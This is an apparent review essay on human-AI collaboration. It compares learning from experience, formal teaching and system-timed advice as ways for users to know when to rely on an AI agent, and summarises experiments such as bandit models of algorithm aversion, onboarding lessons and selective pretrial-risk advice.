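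Teams were much worse at timing. Of their mutings, 9% came at the best moment, 73% came late, and 18% came early, on average by about ten questions in a 20-question match. The late mutings are weak evidence of poor learning. The oracle's timing is based on errors that haven't happened yet, while a team must see some errors before it has reason to mute, so even a perfect learner who started with no information would often be late.

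Teams did even better on the tournament's adoption decisions, where they gave their own answer first and then saw answers from both agents. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two agents' answers, so the teams achieved complementarity. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to switch from a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where an agent offered the right one. They did badly when one agent repeated their mistake and the other had the right answer, sticking with the mistake in 20 of 31 cases.

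Little of this success seems to have come from knowing the agents' limits. When teams revised an answer, they relied on the two agents' agreement in about 55% of cases, their own knowledge of the subject in about a third, and an agent's reputation in about 2%. The change over time is better evidence for learning by experience. When the two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. But the questions and the agents also changed between rounds, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

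### When declining the agent ends the learning

Users can fail to learn an agent's limits from experience if they see how it performs only when they use it. A few early failures can make them give up a useful agent for good, because they then stop seeing how it performs. Lucky early successes do less lasting harm, because users who keep using the agent keep seeing its mistakes.

This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options of unknown value. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which players choose among several machines, and each pull reveals only that machine's payout. A player can exploit the machine that has paid best so far or explore the others to learn more about them. Exploring costs money now but may lead to better choices later.

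To explain algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake even when it would help on average, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021) model asking for help as a bandit problem in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*. In each round, a simulated user chooses between relying on themselves and asking the AI, and keeps a tally of right and wrong answers for each option. The user always finds out whether their own answer was right, but finds out whether the AI was right only in rounds when they ask it.

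Each tally gives a range of plausible accuracies, which the model describes with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) behaves roughly like a record of a right answers and b wrong ones, including whatever the user believed at the start. The user then compares optimistic estimates. If U is the 90th percentile of each distribution and c is the cost of asking, the user asks when

U(AI) − c > U(self)

An option that the user has hardly tried has a wide range of plausible accuracies and so a high U, which encourages the user to try it. But one error can end this exploration. In the simulations, users start with Beta(7, 4) for themselves, Beta(0.1, 0.1) for the AI and c = 0.1. U(self) is then about 0.81 and U(AI) is almost 1, so the user asks the AI, because U(AI) is still about 0.90 after subtracting c. If the AI's answer is wrong, its distribution becomes Beta(0.1, 1.1) and U(AI) drops to about 0.31.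 Subtracting c leaves 0.21, so the user works alone, and the AI's distribution stops changing because the user no longer asks. The user would ask again only if U(self) fell below 0.21, which will not happen to someone who is usually right.

One of the simulated users gave up on the AI for good after a single early error. If the AI is right 81% of the time, 19% of such users would get an error on their first request and abandon a partner that is better than they are, even though they have no prejudice against AI and follow a sensible strategy.

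An error boundary makes the problem worse because the user has to learn about several kinds of situation. Suppose the user keeps separate tallies for five kinds of task, and the AI is right 81% of the time on each. About 35% of users (0.81 to the power of 5) would get a right answer on their first request in all five. The other 65% would get a wrong first answer on at least one kind of task and wrongly give up on using the AI for it.

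Kumar and colleagues compared the model with 40 people who judged in 240 trials whether a cloud of dots was moving mostly left or right. After answering, participants could ask a simulated AI for advice. They were right 69% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 81% of the time. Participants asked for advice less often as the experiment went on. Some stopped after a few trials, while others asked throughout, much as the simulated users did.

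The match is only general, since the researchers did not fit the model to individual participants. The model also predicts that people will stop asking, even without early errors, if the gain in accuracy isn't worth the time, and some participants may have decided that 12 percentage points was too small a gain. The experiment also had no boundary for participants to learn between cases where the AI did better than people and cases where it did worse. *Metacognitive Bandits*, a shorter account of the same work by Kumar, Patel and colleagues, reports that the AI beat people on both the easier displays (93% against 78%) and the harder ones (69% against 61%).

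### Replies to the bandit objection

The objection applies mainly to delegation. Someone deciding whether to adopt the agent's output sees that output even if they reject it, and can check it once the outcome is known. In the assembly-line game, a player who overrides Marvin can compare its verdict with the computed answer. Rejected advice also seems to affect later decisions. In Pandya and colleagues' game, players named a machine before seeing an agent's suggestion. They switched to the suggestion only about 4% of the time, but the suggestions influenced which machines they chose later.

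Delegation can also leave users other sources of evidence. Tournament teams watched their opponents' agents play, and they still saw a muted agent's answers in the adoption part of the match. Those answers were of limited use because each agent used separate components for the two parts, so a team could learn that an agent knew a lot without learning whether it interrupted too soon.

A second reply is that real users rarely start with as little confidence in the AI as the simulated ones. The starting belief Beta(0.1, 0.1) is so weak that the first answer overwhelms it. If the user instead starts with Beta(8, 2), as if the AI had already given eight right answers and two wrong ones, U(AI) − c is about 0.78 after one error. The user stops asking for a while, but if they are right 69% of the time, their own U falls below that value after about 20 rounds and they try the AI again. Such optimistic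 starting beliefs appear to be common. Participants in Kelly and colleagues' experiment who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Optimism does not protect everyone, however, since some people in the dot experiment stopped early.

Users can also test an agent when little depends on the result. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, observed 21 people playing chess with an AI partner. On each move, one partner chose the type of piece and the other chose where to move it. Some players let the AI choose on turns with an obvious move, to find out how competent it was. One wanted to see whether it would rescue a piece under threat. Such tests reveal more about gross incompetence than about failures in difficult positions.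 Other players reacted as the bandit model predicts. One lost a knight to an early mistake by the AI and from then on tried to limit the moves available to it.

These replies only partly answer the objection. They work best when the agent's output stays visible or testing it takes few resources, and worst when using the agent takes many resources and the outcome appears much later. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines a setting of the second kind, where people must work out which earlier suggestion caused a bad result. It counts departures from an expected pattern of following or correcting the AI as attribution errors. But some participants never saw the sequence of suggestions that defined the pattern, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

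### Whether language-model agents have learnable limits

The tournament's agents were recognisably stronger in some subjects than in others, and teams responded to these differences. So people can learn where language-model agents tend to fail, at least at the coarse level of subject. But the question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI, which may have made the failures more regular than they are in ordinary work. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

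The assembly-line game is a poor guide to how users learn a language model's limits within a subject, because requests to a model have no short list of features like size, shape and colour. Two requests that look alike to the user may differ in a way that makes one succeed and the other fail. Bansal and colleagues name this mismatch as a cause of stochastic boundaries, and their players barely improved when there was noise on both sides of the boundary.

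Words may still capture some of the structure. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) prompts a language model to turn a collection of an AI's mistakes into short descriptions of the questions the AI tends to get wrong. These descriptions are useful only if the mistakes cluster in ways that people can recognise, and users could in principle find the same clusters themselves.

Users learn an agent's limits more slowly when the agent is more accurate. The worker in the assembly-line game accepted at least five wrong verdicts before settling on a rule with two conditions. If an agent fails once in 200 tasks, a user needs about 1,000 tasks to see five failures, and an update may change which tasks it fails on before then. Users have fewer mistakes to avoid with an accurate agent, but where a single failure can do serious harm, few users will have enough experience to predict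 it.

Developers can still follow part of the design advice by limiting an agent to the kinds of task it does reliably, although they cannot set a language model's error boundary as the experimenters set Marvin's. Gor and colleagues recommend letting users switch an agent on or off by topic and showing them where it has succeeded and failed. A running record would also help users who have stopped asking the agent for help, provided it includes the tasks on which they declined that help. There is little evidence yet about which patterns of error people handle best. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that few earlier studies have compared them.

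## The view that users must be taught when to use the agent

Users who learn only from experience have to make mistakes to learn, and they can still miss a pattern altogether, as people in the speech-translation experiment seem to have done with sports. Those who favour teaching want someone to find the agent's strengths and weaknesses in advance and show them to users. One collection of errors can then help every user, including those who would otherwise first see a rare failure when a lot depends on it.

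Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, give several reasons why users are unlikely to build an accurate mental model of an AI by themselves. Users cannot see how the AI reaches its output, it may treat two nearly identical inputs differently, and people tend to expect it to make the mistakes a human would make. Developers who know where an agent fails may need to warn users instead of repairing it. Cabrera and colleagues argue that repairing one weakness in a neural network often creates others, and that the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find. Users may therefore have to work around a known fault for a long time.

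Users of very accurate agents may need teaching too, because they tend to interfere too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes radiologists and baggage screeners who overrule systems more accurate than they are and get worse results than the systems would alone. One of its proposals is for such systems to show users which kinds of cases the systems handle well and which badly.

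There is no standard way to teach users when to use the agent. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that no method of team training is universally accepted, and calls for experiments with many types.

### Practice in calling on the agent

Wu and colleagues ran two small pilots with their transit game, in which players can ask an agent for help by voice. The first pilot had eight volunteers, split into two groups of four. All received the same instructions and tutorial, then played two practice sessions. One group practised freely and could ignore the agent. For the other group, in the first session an experimenter told players which tasks to request and when, and in the second they had to use the agent for their next action every 30 seconds. Both groups then played four test sessions in which they could do as they liked.

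All four guided players kept using the agent, making about one request for every 12 manual actions. Only one of the four who had practised freely used it at all. However, the guided players did not deliver more passengers. In a second pilot, all five new volunteers used the agent after guided practice, but there was no comparison group.

These are very small numbers. If the training had no effect and five of the eight players in the first pilot were going to use the agent anyway, random assignment would still put four of those five in the guided group one time in 14. Scores also varied widely between players, so with four people per group the pilot could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

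Wu and colleagues suggest that repeated requests made asking the agent almost automatic, which left players more attention for designing the network. Free practice may have taught players more about network design, which could have cancelled out this advantage. A simpler explanation is that the guided practice did not teach players when the agent was worth asking. A player who must make a request every 30 seconds becomes fluent in the commands, but asks whether or not it helps.

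In the 2025 study by Lange and colleagues, guided players again worked with the agent much more, and this time they also tended to score higher. An after-the-fact comparison in the study suggested that help matters most in the highest-stakes periods. If that is right, trainers should spend less time getting people to use the agent and more time showing them when those periods occur.

### Reading about the agent or practising with it

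In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting to know an agent before a simulated surveillance mission. The participant flew one aircraft and the agent flew another, and they had four minutes to identify as many targets and weapons as they could. They could identify a target from a safe distance, but had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it. The agent's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to have the agent identify the weapons.

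The agent flew in every round, so participants chose only how much to direct it. They could leave it in an automatic mode, set its priorities or steer it point by point.

Of the 60 participants, 20 read a six-page document about how the agent chose its targets and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent, and the remaining 20 had neither. Everyone then played four rounds.

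Readers understood better how the agent worked. Thirteen participants, nine of them readers, said that knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses had helped. But eight readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read, and most participants found the agent's formulas too complicated to use during play.

People who had practised with the agent knew less about its reasoning but could predict some of its behaviour at least as well. When asked whether the agent would detour to identify targets on its way somewhere else, 89.5% answered correctly, compared with 80% of readers and 75% of those with no preparation. They had also been able to try the automatic mode before the rounds counted. Eight of them said it worked well, compared with two people in the other groups. Six people in those groups avoided it because they did not understand it and were unwilling to experiment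 during rounds that counted.

Both prepared groups sent the agent after weapons more often than the unprepared group, especially in the first two rounds. Yet average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 after reading, 1,295 after joint practice and 1,275 with no preparation.

The scoring rules help explain why better use of the agent did not raise scores. A team could earn a large bonus for finishing early (the highest anyone got was 1,260 points), but only if it identified every weapon, which the agent could not do alone in the time available. Many readers gave the agent all the dangerous work. This kept their own aircraft undamaged, and they typically scored about 1,300, but they could not reach the top scores. They had correctly learned that the agent could take more damage, but they applied this too broadly. Still, their caution made some sense, because many players who took risks lost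 more points from damage than they gained by finishing early.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration. That is sensible given what each group missed, but they did not test the combination.

### Finding out what to teach

Bowers and colleagues could write an accurate document because they had programmed the agent's rules. Nobody programs where a trained model will make errors, so someone has to find out where it does before teaching users. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to extract these lessons from data. Onboarding here means a short course that users take before they start working with the AI.

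Hussein Mozannar had described an earlier version of the method to MIT News as a teaching phase in which people would see the model's strengths and weaknesses "for themselves". Participants studied groups of cases and wrote their own descriptions of them. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and participants who wrote accurate ones did better than the rest, so the newer method supplies the descriptions.

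The method starts with two sets of human decisions. In one, people do the task alone. In the other, they have the AI's advice but no training, and the researchers record when they use the advice. Comparing the human and AI answers with the correct ones shows whether using or ignoring the AI would have been better in each case.

An algorithm then looks for regions, or groups of similar cases, in which people's present habits are wrong. It first turns each image or question into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. It then searches for neighbourhoods where a single piece of advice, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would bring the largest gain:

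gain = sum over cases in the region of (loss with present habits − loss when following the advice)

Suppose a region contains 100 images, and the AI is right on 90 of them and people alone on 70. If people use the AI on a random 20, they will get about 74 right (18 with the AI and 56 without it). If they followed advice to use the AI on all 100, they would get 90 right, a gain of 16. If they already used the AI on all 100, the gain would be zero and the region would not need a lesson, however good the AI was. The algorithm also rejects regions that are very small or very large, or where the same advice would be wrong too often.

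Next, a language model describes each region in plain words, starting from 15 examples inside the region and five outside. The algorithm then finds an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In one example, the model first described motorways at night in varied weather. After a comparison with a busy city street, it added that the road was free of traffic, which set the region apart.

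Users first see a card showing how accurate the AI and people are, overall and for some types of case. Each lesson then covers one region. The user judges an example while seeing the AI's output, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see the description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of the AI and of people in that region, and a gallery of further examples. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

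The regions are only approximate. When Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and people whose strengths they knew in advance, the algorithm's regions hardly matched the true ones on road images. Agreement was 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and rival methods did about as badly. A lesson can still be useful if its advice is right for most cases in the region, even if the region's edges are wrong.

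### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, which also explained each answer in one sentence. Participants saw the AI's answer every time and could press a button to take it, so these were adoption decisions. During the task, some participants also received a recommendation on whether to use the AI each time a case fell into one of the regions.

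| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: took AI's answer | Questions: accuracy | Questions: took AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| Lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |

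On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, to an average higher than that of the person or the AI alone. People who took the lessons were also faster, at 5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8. Everyone had seen the card summarizing the AI's strengths and weaknesses, so this gain came on top of whatever they learned from it.

Some of the gain may come from practice at spotting traffic lights. Another group scored 80.4% after working through examples chosen by a rival method and finding out whether they and the AI were right, but without receiving descriptions or advice. Mozannar and colleagues point out that only their own lessons produced a statistically significant improvement over no lessons. But scores after the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the experiment does not establish that the descriptions caused the improvement.

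The lessons had no effect on the question-answering task. Mozannar and colleagues attributed this to the wide gap between human and AI accuracy, and to GPT-3.5's explanations, which often showed that the model could not find an answer and so let users see some of its weaknesses without lessons.

Recommendations during the task had mixed results. On traffic lights, people who had taken no lessons were 4.2 points more accurate with recommendations, though this difference could be chance. People who had taken the lessons were less accurate with them. On the questions, people without lessons were 5.2 points less accurate with recommendations and took about six seconds longer per question, but the evidence for the drop in accuracy is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons.

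### Warnings at the moment of decision

Cabrera and colleagues also gave users information during the task, but they reported how the AI performed and left the decision to the user. Their behaviour descriptions were short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 people, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions: no AI, AI, and AI with descriptions. Each person labelled 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten items from two groups where it performed poorly. The descriptions appeared with those ten items.

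In the first task, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those given the AI and descriptions were more accurate than those without AI, but less accurate than the AI alone. In the second task, people classified satellite images. They were right about 90% of the time unaided, and neither form of help made a significant difference. In the third task, people identified birds, and the group given descriptions did better than both unaided people and the AI alone.

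The descriptions seem to have helped in two ways. People who had the AI but no descriptions often accepted its mistakes on two similar woodpeckers, which people working without the AI could tell apart. Those whose descriptions warned them about this weakness went back to their own judgement and avoided the mistakes. With hotel reviews, the descriptions helped on items they didn't cover, apparently because knowing where the AI was weak made people more willing to accept its answers elsewhere.

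The warnings on the reviews achieved little, although they contained enough information to act on. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on reviews with many exclamation marks, reversing its verdict will be right 80% of the time. Participants do not seem to have realized this. A warning is more useful if it also tells people what to do instead, or if they can already do the task themselves, as with the woodpeckers.

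This evidence for descriptions is weaker than it looks. Adding descriptions to the AI did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. The only significant difference in overall accuracy was between people with descriptions and people without any AI. Participants had also been told that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items they saw. The descriptions may have helped partly by correcting that claim, which an accurate overall figure would also have done.

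A later experiment, *Beyond Predictions* (2025), found no clear advantage in showing people the AI's assessment of itself rather than a simpler signal, an explained confidence level. People classified 78.0% of cases correctly without AI, 82.5% with advice and the explained confidence level, and 81.5% with advice and the self-assessment.

Most of these experiments use separate yes-or-no or multiple-choice cases. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human-AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger and colleagues (2025) instead used a task that keeps changing as the person acts, and found that explaining the AI's weaknesses improved joint performance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, where they argue that guidance should help most when people and AI are good at different kinds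 of cases.

### More use without better results

The main weakness of the teaching view is that training can make people use an agent more without making them use it better. The transit-game pilots are one example, and Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light task is a larger one. With recommendations added to the lessons in that task, people took the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, up from 25.5%, but accuracy fell from 82.6% to 79.9%.

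The decision rule explains how this can happen. People alone were right on 78.5% of the images and the AI on 79.0%. Handing over another 41% of the images at random therefore raises accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so almost all of the possible benefit comes from choosing the right images to hand over.

Compulsory use can even do harm. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a large retailer, who all had the same AI tool. Pairs who had to follow a protocol for using it together wrote far fewer documents, and worse ones, than pairs who used it as they pleased. The protocol also dictated how colleagues worked with each other, so the AI may not have caused the worse results. By contrast, training that presented the AI as a thought partner was associated with higher quality among the best documents.

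Defenders of teaching can reply that these interventions promoted use instead of teaching judgement. When Mozannar and colleagues taught people which images to leave to the AI, use rose by only 9 points, while accuracy rose by 5.4. Even if practice accounts for part of that improvement, the result shows that a course can raise accuracy without a large increase in use. The reply is a good one for adoption but remains mostly untested for delegation, because the transit-game training did not teach players which situations suited the agent.

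Supporters of this view can also argue that people must use an agent before they can learn anything about it. Three of the four players who practised freely never used the agent in the test sessions, so they could not find out where it helped. Like the simulated users who gave up after one error, they could have missed its benefits indefinitely. Guided practice gets people to use the agent, and better results may take more than four test sessions to appear. The higher scores in Lange and colleagues' study fit this argument, but they do not show that players' judgement improved with time.

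Teaching may also only give people a head start. In the surveillance game, the unprepared group began sending the agent after weapons in the later rounds without instruction. In Cabrera and colleagues' satellite task, people with descriptions started well ahead of those without AI but finished at about the same level. A head start matters a lot when early mistakes are dangerous or expensive, but much less when people will do a task for months, see the results quickly and can tolerate some early errors.

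The preparation needed for teaching also limits where it is practical. Mozannar and colleagues needed a large set of cases with known answers and records of how people performed with and without the AI. An organisation can collect these for road images or exam questions, but few have them for open-ended work such as writing a report, where there may be no single right answer. Organisations may also have to repeat the preparation whenever an update changes the agent's errors.

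### How seldom researchers measure learning

Experiments rarely give people much chance to learn about an agent, either from a teacher or on their own. Berger and colleagues re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The typical study had one session, no practice trials and about 30 tasks, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the 74 gave this feedback in any condition. Three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed over time, and none compared people who received feedback with people who did not.

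Feedback seems to matter most when the AI also explains its answers. Berger and colleagues found that teams given explanations but no feedback performed 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner. Teams given both performed 0.30 above, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because people can use an explanation only after they have learned, from seeing the right answers, when to believe it.

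If so, teaching and experience work better together than either alone, and Mozannar and colleagues were right to let users try an example and see the answer before giving them the rule. But the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many other ways, and Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary the opportunity to learn can establish the cause. An experiment comparing teaching with experience would need four groups (lessons only, feedback only, both, and neither) and enough rounds to show whether the untaught users catch up.

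## The view that the system should decide when to help

Users who learn from experience or teaching must judge when the agent's help is worth having. In a third approach, the system makes most of that judgement and offers help only when it predicts that the help will improve the result. The user still makes the final decision, so this differs from dividing the cases between human and AI in advance.

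A system that always gives advice often gives it to people who would do better without it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People's first estimates were at least as accurate as an algorithm's in 66% of cases, and more accurate in 36%. In about a third of the cases where people were more accurate, their estimates got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

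Like teaching, this approach draws on many past cases at once, but it also saves users the work of deciding whether to use the agent. In the chess experiment by Nargund and colleagues, one player called choosing a piece for the AI to move "double thinking", because it meant predicting how the AI would move it.

### Estimating the value of advice

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, set out how a system could make this decision. For a case x, let r₀(x) be a person's expected loss without advice and r₁(x) their expected loss after seeing it. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, these are simply error rates. Then

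value of advice = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

The system sets d(x) to 1 to show the advice or 0 to withhold it, and tries to minimise

average of [(1 − d(x))r₀(x) + d(x)r₁(x)]

The system may be limited in how often it can show advice, for example because the advice requires an expensive test. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is a threshold rule. The system shows advice only where the advice has positive value, and if the limit doesn't allow all of those cases, it picks the ones with the largest value.

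Suppose 100 cases fall into three types:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Errors without advice | Errors with advice | Value of advice per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30 | 12 | 6 | +0.20 |
| Medium | 20 | 4 | 3 | +0.05 |
| Easy | 50 | 5 | 8 | −0.06 |

People make 21 errors if they never see advice and 17 if they always see it. They make 14 if the system shows advice only on hard and medium cases. If the system can show advice on at most 30 cases, it should show it only on the hard ones, and people then make 15 errors.

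The person, not the AI, makes the errors in the fourth column. Even accurate advice has no value if people ignore it, and good advice can have negative value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses one cause of negative value, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's view as new evidence although it overlaps with what they already know. When the overlap is high, assisting the person is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

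The system has to estimate a person's error rates with and without advice, but someone who has judged a case under one condition can't judge it afresh under the other. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore have different people judge each case under the two conditions and fit a model to each set of answers, so the estimates describe an average member of the group.

Bad estimates can make selective advice worse than none. In the example, a system that mistakenly showed advice only on the easy cases would raise the number of errors from 21 to 24. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on this damage:

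extra loss compared with no advice ≤ √s × e − t × s

Here s is the share of cases with advice, e is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated value, and t is the lowest estimated value at which the system shows advice. If s is 25%, e is 0.10 and t is zero, the policy can cause at most five more errors per 100 cases than giving no advice. If t is raised to 0.10 and the system still advises on 25% of cases, the limit falls to 2.5 per 100.

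### Noti and Chen's experiment

Noti and Chen tested selective advice on the pretrial task with 1,096 online workers. Each participant estimated the risk for 50 defendants, in steps of 10%. For each defendant, they gave their own estimate first. A second model, the advising policy, then determined whether to show the algorithm's estimate, based on both estimates and the description of the defendant. If the algorithm's estimate was shown, the participant could revise their own.

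The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 other people had made without help. It learned to predict when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. This is simpler than predicting how much the advice would help, because it leaves out how the person will respond.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of five groups. In the table, timing is correct if the algorithm's estimate appears when it is more accurate than the participant's and stays hidden when it is not. One score is 1 minus the error, and the other is 1 minus the squared error, which penalises large errors more heavily.

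| When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Correct timing | Score (error) | Score (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| When the trained policy chose | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Only when it was more accurate | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 |

People did better with the trained policy than with constant advice on both squared error and plain error. On squared error, constant advice already brought most of the improvement over no advice, while on plain error most of it came from choosing when to give advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 and 0.80, so people with the trained policy did better than it on one measure and worse on the other.

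The policy also changed the kind of mistake people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, people with constant advice wrongly classed 38.0% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 22.9% for people with the trained policy. But the share of violators they classed as low risk rose from 41.8% with constant advice to 51.4% with the trained policy. This trade-off could do more harm than good where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

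Selective advice seems to have helped people learn. Their first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 62.5% of cases with the trained policy, 58.0% with constant advice and 52.5% with none. This share rose during the session only in the two groups whose advice came at well-chosen times. As people improved, the trained policy showed them less advice. However, their first estimates improved only weakly when measured against what the defendants did.

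Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who saw all its estimates almost stopped doing so themselves. People with no advice estimated zero risk 10.5% of the time, and those with the trained policy did so 11.0% of the time. These zero estimates were more accurate than people's average estimate, so constant advice discouraged estimates that people made well.

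None of the five groups could ask for advice, so the experiment does not show that a system chooses better moments than users do. Giacchetta and colleagues made that comparison in two user studies. In one task, teams did better when the system chose the moments, and in the other they did about as well either way. To see how much people's responses mattered, the researchers replaced participants' answers with the AI's prediction wherever participants had seen it. The results suggest that people followed advice less when they had not asked for it, which may have reduced the benefit of better timing.

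### Training the model for the team

A developer can also change the agent so that it is dependable in the cases where people will use it. Bansal and colleagues use this idea to analyze whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate. With the payoffs used earlier, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a person who never errs earns 0.5 by doing the work. That person should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 75%.

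Suppose two models each judge 100 cases. Model A is certain and right on 40 and has 70% confidence on the other 60, of which it gets 42 right, so its accuracy is 82%. Model B is certain and right on 60 and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 right, so its accuracy is 80%. The person accepts the answers the model is certain of, which earn 1 each, and solves the other cases, which earn 0.5 each. The total is 40 + 30 = 70 with model A and 60 + 20 = 80 with model B. The total is lower with model A, although it is more accurate, because the person never uses the 42 answers it gets right at 70% confidence.

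The argument assumes that users choose rationally and take the model's stated confidence as its true chance of being right, as the simulated users in Bansal and colleagues' tests do. If real users accept answers at 70% confidence, or solve cases themselves when the stated confidence is 100%, the model that is best for simulated users may not be best for them.

The training target can also mismeasure how much a model helps. Bansal and colleagues' formula gave an accepted right answer 0.6 points if the model's confidence was 80% and 0.9 if it was 95%, although the user earns 1 either way. On one set of credit-risk data, the original linear model scored 0.487 by this formula, just below the 0.5 the person could earn alone. Retraining made the model so unconfident that the person solved every case. But based on its actual right and wrong answers, the original model had earned the team 0.575,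 so the retraining removed useful help.

### Suggestions that users may not follow

In tasks with several steps, a system has to account for users who may take one suggestion and ignore the next. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) prove with a small example that suggesting the best action can leave people worse off than giving no help.

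A user first goes left or right. Going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user would go left at the start, which is sensible for someone who would choose at random at the second step.

Now suppose an assistant always suggests going right, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability α. They go left at the start with probability 1 − α and earn 0.5. They accept both suggestions with probability α² and earn 1. If they accept only the first, they choose at random at the second step and earn zero on average. So

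expected result = (1 − α)/2 + α²

This exceeds 0.5 only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.25 it is about 0.44, so the assistant has made things worse even though both its suggestions were correct.

Dieckow and Murena's remedy is for the assistant to plan the best suggestion given how likely the user is to accept it and what they will do if they don't. In the example, it should suggest going right at the start only if α is above one half. This planning never does worse than leaving the user alone, provided the assistant knows how the user behaves. An assistant that doesn't know can assign probabilities to a range of possible users and update them after each action.

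Tests of the method used simulated users in a simple navigation task. Planning around the user helped most when users rarely accepted suggestions, and performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often users would accept them. When acceptance declined with each suggestion and the assistant could also say nothing, it saved its suggestions for the most important moments.

A system can avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting what the user can do. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to narrow the set of actions a person could choose from. They tested this with 1,600 people in a game about fighting wildfires. People with the system did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone, so the teams achieved complementarity. The method overrides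 part of the user's judgement, since they cannot pick an action that the system has removed.

### Timed help and help on request

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* compared a help button with an idle timer in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide vehicles out of the way to free a red car. A third of the 66 participants had the button, a third had the timer and a third had no AI. Players began each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent per second and 5 cents for every move the AI made. The AI always followed the shortest solution from the current position.

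The three groups made similar progress, and people without AI kept more of their money than the timer group. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the button. The difference was statistically significant only after *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* adjusted for how much help people had used or how much progress they had made. The timer may have affected both, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer timed help.

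The timer did not estimate whether a player needed help, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that do. But the button group's behaviour suggests that a system could estimate this from pauses, because the typical pause before a request was longer than about 92% of the same player's pauses on that puzzle.

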